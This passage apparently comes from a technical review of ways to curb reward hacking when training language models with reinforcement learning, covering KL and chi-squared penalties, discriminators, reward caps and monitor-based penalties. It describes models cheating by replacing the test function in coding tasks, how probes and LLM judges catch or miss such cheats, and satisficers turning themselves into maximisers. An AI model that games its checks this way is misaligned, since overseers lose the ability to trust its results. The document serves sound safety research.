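A developer can't measure the left side but can maximise the right, which amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A better proxy needs a lighter penalty, since √(1 − ρ²) falls from 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9.

In the three-answer example, where the correlation is 0.88, the model trained with this penalty stops giving the mediocre answer B and gives the bad answer C 5% of the time. The average true value is 0.875, whereas no KL penalty can raise it above 0.862. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.091 over the starting model, and the actual gain is 0.132.

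Chi-squared divergence works better here because it grows with the probability ratio, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. For the disaster whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, χ² is about 100, compared with 1 for the harmless change in wording. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, χ² stays at about 25 in every row while KL approaches zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches, not only to its choices in each one. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but eventually moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower limit on the change in true reward. For a chatbot that answers once, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

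They tested the penalties in five environments:

- Traffic control, where the proxy was average speed and the true reward was commuting time. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster.
- Pandemic policy, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- Glucose control, where the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of patients' health.
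- A chatbot trained on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward.
- A grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training seeds. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
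|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, the ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse but also blocked all improvement. The chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in that simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

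Most of the advantage seems to come from penalising visited states rather than actions, and less from replacing KL with chi-squared. When both penalties applied only to actions, KL did slightly better in three of the five environments. A KL penalty on visited states gave the best pandemic result, at −10.24. On the chatbot task, chi-squared did better by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. All these figures use the best penalty strength for each method as judged by the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation.

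### Distance in a reward model's representation

A penalty can compare answers by how the reward model represents them, rather than by the probabilities of their words. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps predict people's preferences. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting language model's answers in this compressed space, while normal answers from the trained language model stayed close.

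The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's compressed representation and the starting model's average. If the representation were a single number, this would be how many standard deviations it is from the average. With several numbers, the distance also accounts for how they vary together. The model can change its wording freely as long as the representation stays in the usual range, which is why Miao and colleagues say their penalty restricts the model less than KL does.

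Both penalties were tested with the same reward model on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On prompts that tested helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the model with the new penalty 51–62% of the time and the one with the KL penalty 13–17% of the time; the rest were ties. The lead was much smaller on prompts that tested harmlessness, at 30–33% against 24–28%.

This suggests that the new penalty preserves more capability than KL, but GPT-4 judged both the quality of the answers and whether they were hacks, and there was no gold score. The method also needs this particular kind of reward model, because unusual answers were not reliably hacks in an ordinary one. The penalty still measures distance from the starting model, so it could discourage a good answer of a kind that the starting model never gives.

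### A learned discriminator

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the first model's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The reward was zero if an answer failed the automated check, and otherwise it was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer was a demonstration.

They tested this on Countdown-Code, a task in which a model writes a program that combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its program and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. The proxy reward ran the program against the returned test file, and the gold reward used the original. Qwen-2.5-3B first learned from demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating, and then trained on 15,000 problems.

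Damani and colleagues define the hacking rate as the proxy score minus the gold score. It stayed above 96% with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, so the model could have solved at most 4% of the problems honestly in those runs. The KL penalty therefore preserved neither honesty nor capability. With the discriminator and a KL weight of 0.001, the hacking rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from about 20% to 60%, almost as high as when the model trained on the gold reward.

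They attribute this to KL working token by token. A cheating answer can reuse most of the text of an honest one. The KL weights were also small. If the model began by cheating 10% of the time, as in the demonstrations, cheating every time would add only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL. Even the largest weight would then deduct 0.023 from a reward of 1. A much heavier penalty might have reduced the cheating, but in a story-writing task from the same paper, increasing the KL weight already limited the gains in reward.

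The discriminator gives cheating answers a lower reward the more often the model cheats. If 96% of the model's passing answers cheat but only 10% of the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.96), or about 0.09, and an honest answer about 0.96. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of training, then fell back to near zero. Multiplying the discriminator's reward by the test reward mattered because when the researchers added them instead, a detected cheat still earned credit for passing the test.

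An ideal discriminator provides no incentive to reduce cheating below the demonstrations' own rate of 10%, so the rate may not fall as low as 1% on other tasks. The method also needs a fair number of mostly good demonstrations. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability of this kind of training but did not eliminate it.

The discriminator's effect on capability varied between tasks. In a bug-fixing task, it kept the model's edits small, and accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%, the same as in training without it. In story writing, training with it raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on the judge's verdict alone did. More than half of the stories from verdict-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

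## Dropping the closeness penalty in training on checkable tasks

A program can check some answers directly, by comparing a final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the result of that check replaces the reward model's score. Many developers who train models this way have dropped the KL penalty, mainly because they found it slowed learning.

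### Why the penalty should cost more here

Unlike a reward model, a program that checks for the right number is equally reliable however unusual the reasoning before it. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the high precision of the reward as a defining feature of such tasks. The check is still an imperfect proxy, because code can pass its tests without being correct and a model can reach the right number by invalid reasoning. But more of the optimisation pressure improves real capability than with a reward model, so a blanket penalty would block more learning while preventing less harm.

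Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. The exact solution to the penalised objective then multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ), which is about 28 when λ = 0.3. The penalty therefore limits accuracy most on the problems that the starting model solves least often. At this λ, a success rate of 50% rises to 97%, but a success rate of 1% rises only to 22%.

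*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) adds that the penalised optimum can never include an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the limit in practice is the divergence needed to reach a rare answer. Always giving an answer that started with a probability of one in a billion takes 20.7 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by only 0.02 when λ = 0.001.

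Such a small weight can still matter, because reasoning models write very long answers and small changes in wording add up. If the trained model diverges by 0.02 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, the total is 200 nats and the deduction is 0.2.

### Recipes without a penalty

Most of these recipes build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek's original version included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, removed the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length does move far from its starting point. That movement shows that a penalty would have an effect, but not that the effect would be bad.

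Other developers gave more practical reasons. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the penalty let the model reach its full potential without making training less stable. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports that it caused neither overoptimisation nor instability. GLM-4.5 also left the penalty out, and its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), did so to speed up improvement.

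*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a KL penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. It also corrected a fault in the usual way of estimating the penalty. If the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.001, the usual estimate pulls that token back up with a weight of about 99. These rare, very large corrections make training noisy and can degrade the model's answers. The faulty estimate may therefore explain some of the capability that earlier experiments lost to the KL penalty.

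Smaller experiments compare training with and without the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that the Skywork-OR1 project ran on a 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty raised average scores by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

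The difference was smaller in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025). GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.48% to 53.37% with the penalty and to 53.97% without it, so the penalty reduced the gain by about 5%. With the paper's own training method, removing the penalty lowered the score. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, as in the earlier example, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.6 points about two-thirds of the time and at least 2.4 points about 9% of the time. These experiments make a small loss on mathematics likely, but they don't measure it precisely.

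### Keeping the penalty for stability

In some settings, removing the penalty makes training worse. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training without it easily collapsed on questions about space and distance in video, and that a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *SpatialThinker* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on similar questions about images. A KL weight of 0.01 gave the best overall result, 73.7% on one benchmark, and removing the penalty noticeably lowered performance. A chi-squared penalty with the same weight did worse than no penalty on several kinds of question. In both studies, a small penalty seems to have increased capability by stabilising training.

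A penalty can stabilise training without keeping the model near its starting point. In its GRPO runs, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalised divergence from the recent version of the model that had generated the current batch of answers. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each step, but many small steps can still take it far from where it started.

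*Scaling Up RL* (2025) makes the strongest case for keeping a KL penalty in long training runs. It first tried DAPO's techniques and a different sampling temperature to stop the model's answers from becoming too uniform, but found a KL penalty more effective and more stable. It also says the penalty reduces overfitting to spurious rewards. As training continued, however, the penalty began to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. Periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model and resetting the optimiser allowed training to continue for longer.

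In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, k stages multiply an answer's starting probability by exp(kr/λ), as a single stage with a penalty of λ/k would. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.3, the success rate on a hard problem rises from 1% to 22% in the first stage, to 89% after one reset, and to 99.6% after a second. Any advantage over using a weaker penalty must come from how training reaches the optimum, for example through smaller and steadier updates.

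The penalty can also protect abilities outside the trained task. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Without a penalty, their reasoning improved faster and peaked at higher scores on reasoning tasks, but performance later declined. With a penalty, reasoning improved more slowly and steadily, and the models did consistently better on general benchmarks.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

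Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how a KL penalty affects capability when the checker makes mistakes. They trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits between 2 and 9. There are 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors fixed.

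Their measure of hacking is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems. A model optimised exactly under a KL penalty has the same hacking rate as the starting model. For example, a starting model might give the correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that is also rewarded 5% of the time. Both answers earn the same reward, so exact optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and one rewarded answer in nine is wrong at every penalty strength.

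Ordinary training differs from this because all the problems share the same parameters. Suppose the checker accepts 17 as an answer to only one problem. Training on that problem makes 17 more likely, but training on the other 63 makes it less likely, because it scores below the average answer on them. Those updates also make 17 less likely on the problem where the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts 17 on every problem, none of the updates makes it less likely.

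The starting model had an accuracy of 0.441 and a hacking rate of 0.128. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut the hacking rate to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 0.974. When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, the hacking rate averaged 0.160 and accuracy averaged 0.840. The hacking rate varied widely across the ten seeds, from 0.02 to 0.56, and its median was below the starting rate. The result was clearer with a learning rate three times higher, which raised the hacking rate in every seed, by 0.600 on average.

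To confirm that sharing was responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The hacking rate then no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the separate copies reached 0.959 accuracy.

A KL penalty removes the helpful effect of sharing along with the harmful one. In the case where each problem had its own wrong answer, raising the KL weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and returned the hacking rate to its starting value. That hacking rate limits accuracy to about 0.87, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the loss. The rest comes from wrong answers that the model keeps giving because of the penalty, even though the checker rejects them. Applying the exact solution to the starting probabilities gives an accuracy of about 0.82, so the loss is almost exactly what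 the theory predicts.

Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of correct and incorrect accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. When the checker accepts one wrong answer everywhere and the higher learning rate is used, unpenalised training ends with a hacking rate of about 0.73, so holding the rate at 0.13 would be a large improvement. But the checker's reward is close to its maximum whether or not the penalty would help, so a developer cannot use the reward to tell.

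They also give an approximate rule for predicting the direction. Training tends to amplify a wrong answer if the share of its probability that falls on problems that accept it exceeds the model's current pass rate. The share is weighted by how strongly training on one problem affects another. Because the pass rate rises during training, the model may first learn a wrong answer and later unlearn it. The rule covers only one of the ways problems affect each other, and the other effects are about as large.

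Fixing the checker can work better than restricting the model, provided the developer fixes the right errors. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. Removing either type eliminated 64 errors, but removing the shared answer gave an accuracy of 0.987, compared with 0.909 for removing the specific ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

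The experiment establishes a mechanism, but the size of its effect in large language models is unknown. The researchers planted the wrong answers in the starting model, whereas a language model may find exploits by itself. Shared errors in the experiment are also the same two-digit answer, while a language model could express the same kind of mistake in many different ways.

### Rewards without a checker

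If no program can check a model's answers, a developer can reward the model for being confident in them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 6,753 programming problems. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose and then fell. By step 100 the average answer had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 700–1,000, because the model could raise its confidence by writing less.

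The table compares accuracy with no penalty and with a KL weight of 0.005.

| Reward | No penalty: peak | No penalty: end | KL penalty: peak | KL penalty: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform guess) | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy (certainty about each next token) | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy (probability of the chosen tokens) | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
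| Probability disparity (lead of the top token over the second) | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

The penalty had little effect on peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline. The large difference in final self-certainty scores is misleading because the penalised model's score comes from step 80 and the unpenalised model's from step 200. By step 80, the penalised model's answers had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. Jin and colleagues found a similar delay in collapse with a 7-billion-parameter model. They tried only one positive KL weight, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse.

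Collapse also depends on the model. Qwen3-4B reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench when trained on self-certainty, compared with 34.6% when trained with GRPO on real tests, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. The smaller model, however, trained with GRPO on real tests and no KL penalty, reached 15.4% at step 100, still wrote answers of about 5,300 tokens, and showed no sign of collapse.

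## Capping the proxy score

Unlike a KL penalty, a cap limits the score itself. It gives no extra reward for a proxy score above some level, or even penalises it. If the proxy is reliable up to that level, training can apply as much pressure as it takes to get there.

The simplest cap replaces each answer's score r with min(r, c). The table applies this to the three-answer example, where the good answer A scores 0.62, the mediocre answer B scores 0.48 and the bad answer C scores 0.64. A weak KL penalty (λ = 0.005) also applies, but without the cap the model still gives answer C most of the time.

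| Cap c | Probability of answer C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 or lower | 2.0% | 0.743 |
| 0.49 | 3.5% | 0.848 |
| 0.55 | 3.9% | 0.880 |
| 0.62 | 3.9% | 0.880 |
| 0.63 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.64 or higher | 69% | 0.555 |

A cap of 0.48 gives all three answers the same score, so training changes nothing. A cap of 0.64 has no effect. A cap between these values can remove C's lead over A while keeping A ahead of B, which raises the true value to 0.880. The best result from a KL penalty alone was 0.862.

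A cap still penalises all high scores. If a fourth answer scored 0.7 because it really was better than A, a cap of 0.62 would remove the incentive to learn it.

Caps prevent one failure that KL penalties cannot. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a model gained 10 points of proxy score by giving enormously overrated answers one time in 20,000. With a cap of 100 points, those answers could add at most 0.005 points.

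### Several reward models at once

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) limited the model's average score instead of each answer's score. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the real one in wording and phrasing. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. As a substitute for the true objective, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

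Training on either reward alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward level at the peak is called the *proxy point*. The best combination of the two rewards differed from the two separate proxy points, so the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores and found its highest point. Thresholds based on this joint peak worked better than thresholds based on the separate ones.

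They then compared five ways of training:

| Method | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on KL | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the proxy points | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Maximise the rewards, but keep each below its proxy point | Respected the limits, but trained unstably and scored lower |
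| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its proxy point | Second best; the intent reward drifted past its point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward exactly at its proxy point | Best at the end of training |

In ξ-PPO, each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. When the average reward is below its target, the weight rises and training pushes the reward up harder. When the average is above the target, the weight falls, and if it becomes negative, training penalises further reward.

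The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT were the best from ten runs of each method, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when both trained for three times as long, though this test used only three seeds.

In theory, a KL penalty can reach every model that ξ-PPO can. Minimising the KL divergence for given average rewards multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the multipliers. The ordinary penalised objective has the same solution if the developer chooses the right fixed weights. In the three-answer example, holding the average proxy score at 0.619 gives the same model as a KL penalty of λ = 0.034, with a true value of 0.862. Any advantage of ξ-PPO must come from finding good weights or from the path training takes. Moskovitz and colleagues note that training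 with the best multipliers fixed from the start may not converge to the same result.

### The cost of finding the cap

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested thresholds 10% below and 10% above the proxy points. The low thresholds gave faster progress at first, but the evaluation score levelled off at a lower value. The high thresholds let the rewards rise past the point where they were useful, which also lowered the score. A 10% shift is large here, because training on intent alone moved the intent reward only between roughly 0.44 and 0.50.

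Finding the right threshold requires measurements of the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues could make these easily because a program computed the evaluation score. Human ratings would be much more expensive. If two caps produce models that win 60% and 57% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, reliably telling the models apart takes about 4,200 ratings for each, by the earlier sample-size formula.

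Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by adjusting the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. Ten search runs and a final run, at 128,000 steps each, would take about 1.4 million. But the shorter search sometimes settled on thresholds that were only locally best. It also still queried the true objective, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to it. A developer with that access could instead pick the best checkpoint of an uncapped run.

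Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy breaks down, and conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a limit. If they are right, though, it is also hard to know where to set that limit.

### Smooth ceilings

Instead of a sharp cap, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used a reward that levels off gradually. They compare an answer's score r with the score r₀ of a reference answer from the starting model, and train on

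1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer. It starts near 0.5, where the curve is steepest. Moving from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, but moving from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this shape. The first is that early gains are relatively safe, so the reward should grow quickly at first, but very high scores are more likely to come from reward hacking. The second is that large rewards disrupt the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and a poor critic makes the updates erratic.

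The curve never becomes completely flat, so the answer with the highest raw score also has the highest shaped score, and an exact maximiser with no KL penalty would choose it either way. The ceiling of 1 doesn't restrict the model much by itself either. With a KL penalty of strength λ, it limits the exact solution's divergence to 1/λ, which is 200 nats at the λ of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. The benefit probably comes from how the shaped reward changes a finite training run.

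The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained model's answers on two public benchmarks against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
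| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Smooth ceiling | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping the proxy score probably failed because the ceiling rose with the model's average score. Fixed ceilings worked. In a separate test, lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward but raised the win rate.

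The table exaggerates the benefit because the unshaped model had already collapsed by the end of the run. Fu and colleagues say their method has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The training reward also levels off during this period, so developers can tell when to stop without repeatedly measuring the true objective.

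The results also varied by model and algorithm. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, neither version collapsed, and the final win rate was about 84% without shaping and 81% with it. On 256 test prompts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. With GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, shaping only slowed the decline. The win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without it and ended near 62% with it, while DPO reached about 74%.

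### Caps without training

Caps can also apply while a trained model generates text. The ARGS method scores the most likely next tokens with a reward model and picks the one with the best combination of score and original probability. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested ARGS on Qwen3-8B with increasing weight on the reward. Without a cap, the reward kept rising at higher weights, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the unsteered model's less than 40% of the time. Caps of 2 and 5 points lowered the reward and improved GPT-4's ratings. With the cap of 2, they found no reward hacking at any weight they tried.

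In another test, a cap removed almost all the benefit of one steering method. The average reward was 2.95 without steering. Controlled decoding, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer, raised it to 3.10 without a cap but only to 2.96 with one. With ARGS, another steering method, the cap made little difference (3.29 against 3.26). Wang and colleagues explain that a cap gives excellent answers the same reward as acceptable ones. The figures are proxy scores, so they don't show how much real quality the cap removed.

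Wang and colleagues prefer a curve like Fu and colleagues', but centred separately for each prompt. The centre is an estimate of the average reward the model could reach under the best possible shaping. Their method raised the rewards to 3.37 with controlled decoding and 3.40 with ARGS. On average, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those from unshaped steering in 67% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two equally good methods would also get 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

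Some methods limit only part of the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes caps on the score for each reasoning step, which discourage the model from repeating itself to collect more reward. *LongR* (2026) clipped the lowest rewards instead of the highest, and accuracy on questions about long documents rose from 36.2% to 37.0%. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting the reward into a clean part and a part linked to hacking, then using a Lagrange multiplier to keep only the hacking part below a ceiling. The clean part can then keep rising, provided the split is accurate.

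### Many ways to reach the cap

A capped objective usually has many maximisers. In the three-answer example with a cap of 0.62, a model that always gives A and one that always gives C both get the maximum score, though their true values are 0.9 and 0.4. The table at the start of this section shows a good result only because the KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of answers that were already common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that might get the same score from a flawed proxy.

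In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they tested Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained approach on Alpaca-7B, a larger language model. The constraint held the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing.

Dai and colleagues' data suggest that the proxy's reliability depends on the kind of answer as well as its score. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when an answer contained only tokens that the reward model's training data made plausible, and on 58.1% for other answers. They therefore penalised implausible tokens instead of high scores, which gave the highest gold score of the methods they tested.

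### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option whose expected result is good enough. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that such an agent may have reason to turn itself into a maximiser, even though it may seem safer than one. A maximiser of the same utility does at least as well on average. If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its target.

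A commenter on the post gives the example of Sally, who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She enters a game that gives her 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9, for an expected prize of 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by changing how she will choose later.

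One reply is to cap each outcome instead of the average. An agent that maximises the expected value of min(paperclips, 9) gains nothing by refusing the 9, so Sally would have no reason to change. Such an agent would also reject a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer would accept because the average is 10. Armstrong answers that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. It might go to extreme lengths, such as counting its paperclips obsessively, to become slightly more certain that it has 9.

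Another reply is to penalise overshooting. If the agent's goal is an expected total between 8 and 11 paperclips, becoming an ordinary maximiser would push the total above that range. The penalty removes the incentive to maximise paperclips, but it doesn't rule out extreme ways of reaching the range.

A satisficer may have no reason to avoid maximising, even if it has no reason to prefer it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI that needs a plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car. A plan with a 99.999999% chance also qualifies, however extreme it is, and a plan in which the AI replaces itself with a maximiser probably qualifies too.

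The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. *Defining a limited satisficer* suggests picking the one with the least effort and fewest side effects. To darken a room, such an agent would close the curtains rather than launch a satellite to block the sun. μ-PPO has the same form, with KL divergence as the measure of effort. But KL can assign a small penalty to a rare disaster, and starting a maximiser might take very little effort.

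*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a similar idea for agents that plan with a model of their environment. The designer specifies a range of acceptable expected results on several measures, and the agent uses safety and performance criteria to choose among plans whose expected results fall within that range. The agent never combines the measures into a single score to maximise, but its safety depends on whether the safety and performance criteria exclude extreme plans.

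## Penalising detected cheating in a coding task

Unlike a cap, a targeted penalty can leave honestly earned high scores unchanged. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties on programming problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They had published a smaller round of experiments in December 2025. Both rounds included a control model trained with no loophole available.

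### The loophole

In the first round, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing its tests, which were run by a function called run_tests. The model could cheat by writing its own run_tests, which would replace the real one. The prompt included the function's name but did not mention this loophole.

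An answer counted as cheating if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. With no intervention, it discovered the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it cheated in 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The control model almost never cheated.

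The researchers measured accuracy on 113 new problems without the loophole, so cheating could not raise the score. They sampled ten answers to each problem and trained three models with each method.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

The first method subtracts 3 points from an answer that a detector flags. A successful cheat then scores 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure. The second method discards flagged answers, so they have no effect on the model's update.

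With a perfect detector, which used the real tests, the cheating rate fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with discarding. Both methods also produced models that were significantly more accurate than the control. The remaining cheating with discarding probably came from answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The detector did not flag these answers, so training still rewarded replacing the function.

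The researchers then simulated weaker detectors by reversing a random 10% or 30% of the perfect detector's verdicts. With the 90%-accurate detector, penalised models cheated 15% of the time on average, but this average is misleading because only one of the three runs took up cheating. Most runs in the study either avoided cheating almost entirely or ended up cheating 40–60% of the time. With three runs per method, one unlucky run can change how the methods appear to rank.

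They also tried two detectors that did not need the real tests:

- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right about 80% of the time during training. Penalised models cheated 0% of the time, but one run that discarded flagged answers took up cheating.
- A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time. It still caught roughly 85–95% of cheating answers, and penalising them gave some protection. Two of the three discarding runs took up cheating, and both methods left the models significantly less accurate than the perfect detector or the probe did.

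The probe did better than the 90%-accurate simulated detector because overall accuracy combines two kinds of error with different effects. Missed cheats let the exploit spread, while false alarms mainly slow learning. The researchers had also trained the probe on examples of this loophole and two similar ones, an advantage that developers may lack.

Across all the detectors, higher detector accuracy correlated with better final coding performance (0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for discarding). At the same detector accuracy, discarding left the model about 2.3 percentage points more accurate at coding (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But discarding was less reliable, as cheating rose above 20% in four of the discarding runs and only one of the penalised runs.

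With inoculation prompting, which requests the misbehaviour only during training, some models rarely cheated once the request was removed, while others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding accuracy the most. This may be because a model that earns full reward by cheating is under less pressure to learn to program. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a similar prompt almost eliminated cheating after training in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect seems to depend on the task, the model or the prompt's wording.

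### Why the penalised models beat the control

The researchers did not expect the penalised models to beat the control, and they suggested two explanations. The control might have tried things like replacing a test function, which gained it nothing. Or cheating might accompany poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging cheating also improves reasoning.

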